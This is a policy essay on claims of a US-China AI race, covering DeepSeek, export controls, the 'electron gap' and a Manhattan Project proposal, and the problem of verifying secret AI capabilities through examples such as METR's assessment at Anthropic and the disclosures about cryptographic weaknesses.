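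Investors had expected companies to need fewer chips, but the companies did not cut their spending plans. Microsoft kept to the $80 billion it had announced on 3 January for AI data centres in its financial year, and Meta kept to the $60–65 billion of capital spending it had announced on 24 January. In early February, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced plans to spend about $75 billion, and Amazon about $100 billion. Companies could not have planned spending this large in a week. Executives could also argue that cheaper AI would be used more widely, which would increase demand for chips.

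The clearest effect in Washington was on rules for DeepSeek itself. Several government agencies and states banned its app from official devices within weeks, and members of Congress proposed a wider ban. Their main stated reason was that user data could reach the Chinese government, a concern that did not depend on how much the model cost to train.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Supporters of tighter controls could cite DeepSeek as a strong example. In a report that month, described by Liu and Widder, a House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. But officials had been closing gaps in the chip controls since 2023, and in July the administration agreed to let H20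 sales resume. DeepSeek's progress had not changed in a way that would explain both decisions. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's lobbying better explain the July decision.

Liu and Widder argue that people use claims of an AI race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of a race. The House report fits this pattern, since the committee wanted stricter controls because a Chinese company did well with weakened chips. Liu and Widder's study compares how officials and the public talked about DeepSeek, but it cannot establish how much anyone would have spent without that talk.

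### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a response to China. Its first recommendation, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records, was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would fund long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

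Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Commission's report described Chinese advances in AI and other technologies, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it gave no evidence of a Chinese government race to AGI. A country can have good AI companies without its government running a crash programme to build AGI. American analysts made a similar leap when they inferred a large Soviet missile deployment from continued tests.

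The proposal could still make sense as insurance, since a government might reasonably want AGI first even if nobody else were close. But that is different from arguing that the US is in a race, and anyone making the insurance argument has to consider the risk that an American crash programme would persuade China to start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

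The proposal seems to have had little effect on spending. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research. Private companies were already spending more on AI each year than the Manhattan Project cost in total, even after adjusting for inflation.

### The "electron gap"

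In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that an "electron gap" was putting American leadership in AI at risk. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. OpenAI asked the government to help build 100 gigawatts a year and to extend tax credits to more of the AI supply chain.

China's lead over America in new generating capacity was real, unlike the missile gap, but its implications for AI are less clear. About 357 of the 429 gigawatts China added were solar and wind power. A solar farm might average 15 per cent of its maximum output over a year and a nuclear plant 90 per cent, so a gigawatt of solar supplies far less electricity than a gigawatt of nuclear. Much new American capacity was solar too, so adjusting for this lowers both countries' figures. More importantly, China was building power stations for its factories, homes and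 electric cars as well as data centres, and a country needs enough advanced chips to use surplus electricity for frontier models.

OpenAI had a direct interest because it was planning some of the world's largest data centres and needed power for them. That need also made its complaint about the American grid reasonable, since long waits for connections can delay an American data centre whether or not China builds anything. The comparison with China made an ordinary industrial problem sound like a national security one, but the administration had already promised faster permits and more power for AI in July, three months before OpenAI's letter.

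### Reasons for concern

China's progress is real, and some of its uses are dangerous. In November 2026 two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone could download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committee also described attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

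The committee concluded that Americans could no longer assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. Its own example suggests a lead of five months, counted from the announcement of Mythos, or more than six from the day Anthropic's staff began using it, so the gap had hardly closed. The stronger argument is that a lead of five or six months gives little protection if companies and governments need longer than that to repair their software. A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

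The same committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models. If much of China's progress depends on this, Chinese developers could stay close behind American ones but would find it harder to overtake them. Faster American progress would also give Chinese developers better output to copy, which weakens the case for racing as a way to stay ahead.

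The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that Chinese models were 3 to 12 months behind. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translated summary of its findings on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the models could already support military intelligence analysis and planning, but their energy use and slow responses had prevented wide deployment. These uses do not require AGI or a lead over the United States.

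Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, has compared fears about Chinese AI to the bomber gap. The comparison is weaker for models that outsiders can test. British and American testers can run Kimi K3 and publish the results, whereas American analysts in 1955 could not inspect a Soviet Bison bomber. The testers may disagree by a few months, but they cannot be wrong by a factor of 35, as the missile forecast was. The comparison fits claims about a secret state programme to build AGI much better, because people who believe in the programme have to infer it from what China could do and ought to want.

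In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. He adds that talk of such a race could make it real and weaken support for regulation and cooperation. The existence of good Chinese models does not disprove his claim, since a company can build one to win customers. But his argument would be much weaker if the Chinese government began to direct money and chips towards superintelligence, and outsiders might learn of that late.

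American leaders have used opposite estimates to support similar policies. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress would not take the initiative in regulating AI safety, and warned against losing the country's edge over China. Both men accepted some "guardrails". Two months earlier, Axios had warned that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China caught up. If people argue against regulation both when the lead is comfortable and when it has vanished, the size of the lead probably does not determine their position.

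### Chinese readings and the talks with Xi

Chinese officials reject the American account of a threat. After Amodei's essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that worry about China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in American policy. He also said AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages. The Chinese introduction to the think tank's report, published on Huxiu, describes the supposed threats as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China.

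Chinese state media are less sceptical when an American claim flatters China. Liu and Widder report that the state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. Xinhua presented the H800 chips as proof that export controls had failed, while the House committee cited the same chips as a reason to tighten them. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu were more cautious and pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Public statements from Beijing are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, but American advocates of racing can quote boasts about a record-low gap.

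Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and he and Trump were due to continue their dialogue on AI in mid-November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Amodei's condition that a slowdown preserve the American lead would be difficult to negotiate there, because China would have to accept permanent second place, which Xin objected to. Equal limits on both countries would be easier for Beijing to accept, but American officials who believe that only the lead keeps them safe would have to risk losing it.

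## Checking claims when the evidence is secret

If Trump and Xi agreed to limit AI development, each government would want proof that the other was complying. The best proof would be evidence from inside the companies, such as the scores of their internal models and the methods behind recent improvements. But a rival that saw the methods could copy them. A company that finds a weakness in software or encryption has a similar problem, because the details that would convince a sceptic would also help an attacker.

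### Inspections that reassure and expose

States could save a lot of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman mainly blame the need for monitoring. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to show that it is complying, without revealing so much that it endangers itself. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the information that shows compliance may also reveal targets or other capabilities.

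Suppose two countries agree on a limit, and inspectors see a share t of each country's programme, so they catch a cheat with probability t. A country gains 10 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 15 if the inspectors find out. Inspection deters cheating when

15t > 10(1 − t), or t > 40 per cent.

But inspection also exposes secrets that would help the other side in a war. If this costs the inspected country 12t, and the agreement saves it 6, it will accept inspection only when

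12t < 6, or t < 50 per cent.

Any level between 40 and 50 per cent therefore works. If exposure costs 20t instead, the country will accept no more than 30 per cent, which is too little to deter cheating. The agreement then fails even though both countries would like to stop racing.

Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and among the great powers between the world wars. In Iraq, UN inspectors searching for hidden weapons wanted access to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection could have helped his enemies find him. The trade-off does not rule out every agreement. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, found that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

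AI is a difficult case because the same technology has civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that cooperation depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two apart and how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the economy. A company can use a data centre to answer customers' questions one day and to train a new model the next. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference would probably also see valuable trade secrets.

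### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to some of its confidential information while they worked at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so they were checking the company's records rather than running their own tests.

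METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which showed progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8).

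The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

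Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods instead of more computing) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

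That reason is plausible, since a competitor that knew which methods had worked could skip many failed experiments. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that embarrassed it. METR had some protection against this because it kept control of its conclusions and could say whether they depended on redacted evidence.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have given unusually direct evidence of whether competition was taking resources away from safety work. The cancellation doesn't show what METR would have found.

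METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). No other team can yet repeat METR's assessment, and the article quotes Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face as saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

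### A claim that was too low

Companies can understate their progress as well as exaggerate it. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two, the threshold in its safety framework.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

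In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible word for word, but it made the models look safely below the threshold, when the uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

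Anthropic had a reason to stay below the threshold, because crossing it brings extra requirements. It also had a reason to report faster progress, because it was preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Because these incentives conflict, they don't show why Anthropic chose its wording.

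METR had criticised Anthropic before, despite depending on it for access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size and framing.

Understatement can mislead a rival as much as exaggeration, and it is harder for outsiders to detect when the strongest models are internal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. If a company is progressing at twice its old pace, a three-month delay in disclosure hides as much progress as it used to make in six months.

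### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

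The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A foreign government that knew the dates could estimate how quickly the companies' models were improving.

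Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered secret keys.

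A foreign government could still learn a good deal from the December statement. The companies said that new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, did not have the weaknesses. These standards replace older methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secure connection or verify a signature, so the weaknesses are probably in those older methods.

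The statement also revealed that two AI companies had succeeded independently, which makes it more likely that a third could. Suppose a foreign agency thinks a search for such a weakness has a 2 per cent chance of success. If the weakness is worth 200 and the search costs 10, the expected gain is only 4, so the search is not worthwhile. If the statement raises the chance to 20 per cent, the expected gain rises to 40 and the search becomes worthwhile, even though the agency has learned nothing about the method.

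It is much harder to infer how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true, because a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, which matters for a military secret but hardly at all for a card payment. The statements could also differ because they were written for different audiences.

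The companies' actions are better evidence than the adjectives in their claims. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Rushing such a change is expensive and disruptive, so they probably consider the problem serious. But quantum computers had already given them a reason to make the change eventually.

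If the weaknesses allow a practical attack, the companies could prove this without revealing how the attack works. A sceptic could encrypt a message with a fresh key and ask them to read it. Failing this test would not show that the discovery was false, because the weaknesses might only make an impractical attack somewhat faster. A successful demonstration would encourage other governments to look for the same attack before everyone had replaced the old systems.

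### Who can check, and whom they can convince

The available checks differ mainly in who sees the secrets and who trusts those people.

| Check | Who sees the evidence | What they can publish | Whom they can convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Officials and their technical staff | Results that are not classified or commercially sensitive | Their own government and its allies |
| Private evaluators | A few outside experts | Conclusions, and evidence that the company allows | Researchers, customers and some governments |
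| Confidential reports to regulators | Officials | Usually a short summary or nothing | The regulator |
| Statements to investors | The company and its advisers, and courts if someone sues | The company's statement, usually without its data | Investors |
| Verification between states | Inspectors whom both states accept | What the agreement permits | The states that signed |

Government testers can run a model themselves, as the British institute did with Mythos, and they have access to classified information about attacks. But the American executive order of June 2026 made early access voluntary, and a government that wants its own companies to win is not a neutral judge of their progress.

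Confidential reports are useful when defenders need to act before attackers learn of a problem, as the companies' warnings about cryptography show. Ding's model of a confidential channel supports this, provided the reports don't leak. But every organisation that holds secrets is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others tried to reach its internal data. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

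Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration document contains a false statement about something important, or misleads them by leaving something out. They do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose. A claim about a capability is therefore more credible in that document than on a podcast, because a company that lacks the capability is more likely to have to pay damages for claiming it there.

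Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic, in a filing before its November share sale, wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published its assessment after that filing and before the amended one of 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. But Anthropic had known its own data all along, so the timing alone does not show that METR's report changed the filing.

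The law is much weaker against forecasts and sincere opinions, which make up many claims about AI. Lawsuits also take years and compensate investors for losses on their shares, but offer little to someone harmed because a rival believed the claim and skipped safety tests. Investors could sue over an understated risk too, so the law discourages false modesty as well as boasting.

### Why Beijing may not believe Washington's evidence

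Dario Amodei wants American companies to stay ahead of China, so Chinese officials have reason to distrust an assessment that depends on Anthropic's permission. They could read a report of rapid progress as an attempt to discourage Chinese developers, and a report of slower progress as an attempt to hide continued racing. METR could not easily reassure them by showing them the redacted evidence, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors.

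Suppose American companies promise to slow down, and Washington and Beijing both put the chance that they will comply at 50 per cent. Both also expect an American evaluator to confirm compliance 95 per cent of the time if the companies are complying. If Washington thinks the evaluator would wrongly confirm compliance 10 per cent of the time if the companies were cheating, a favourable report raises its estimate to 90 per cent. If Beijing puts that error rate at 70 per cent, the same report raises its estimate only to 58 per cent. Washington would probably be just as sceptical of a Chinese evaluator.

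Governments more readily believe evidence they collect themselves, as the United States did when its satellites photographed Soviet missile sites. Satellites can also show new data centres and power stations, but not what the computers inside are doing. Inspectors could count chips or compare records of their use. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a controlled pace.

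Proving that a capability exists is easier than proving that it does not. A company can demonstrate a strong model by having it solve new problems under supervision. If the company presents a weak model, inspectors still have to find out whether it has a better one elsewhere. An agreement to slow down depends on proving that stronger models do not exist, so testing only the models that companies choose to present would not be enough.

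### Whether better information would speed up the race

More accurate information could make competitors hurry. A company that learns it is further behind than it thought may cut its precautions, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. This is a serious objection to publishing everything, but it applies differently to information about the level a rival has reached than to information about its methods.

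The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. An AI evaluator could similarly report a model's level on private tests without revealing how the company trained it. METR's published assessment comes close to this, since it gives a rate of progress but leaves out most of the technical explanation.

The separation is imperfect because news that a company has reached a level of capability also shows others that it is possible, as the release of OpenAI's o1 did. METR's finding that AI was substantially speeding up research may likewise persuade other companies to put more computing power into automating their own research.

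Outsiders can also work backwards from a published number. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, started from the estimate that overall progress had doubled. She reasoned that methods must be improving two to three times as fast, because better methods are only one source of progress. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally to those improvements, labour must be roughly four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. She raised this to about ten to allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. A rival could learn from her calculation how valuable automation might be, but not how to achieve it.

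The value of publishing a level also depends on what rivals already believe. If they overestimate the leader, an accurate figure can reduce the pressure to catch up. If they underestimate it, the figure may make them hurry, but secrecy would leave room for rumours and worst-case estimates. Other leading developers probably learned less from METR's headline than the public did, because they could see similar changes in their own research.

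Details of methods are much more useful to a competitor than capability results, and are usually unnecessary for judging whether a company has crossed a threshold. An evaluator still needs to see some of them to check the company's figures. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, revealing internal capabilities helps firms keep a safe pace because each can respond if the other starts racing. Without any such arrangement, a company that hears a rival has pulled ahead can do little except speed up, give up or carry on as before.
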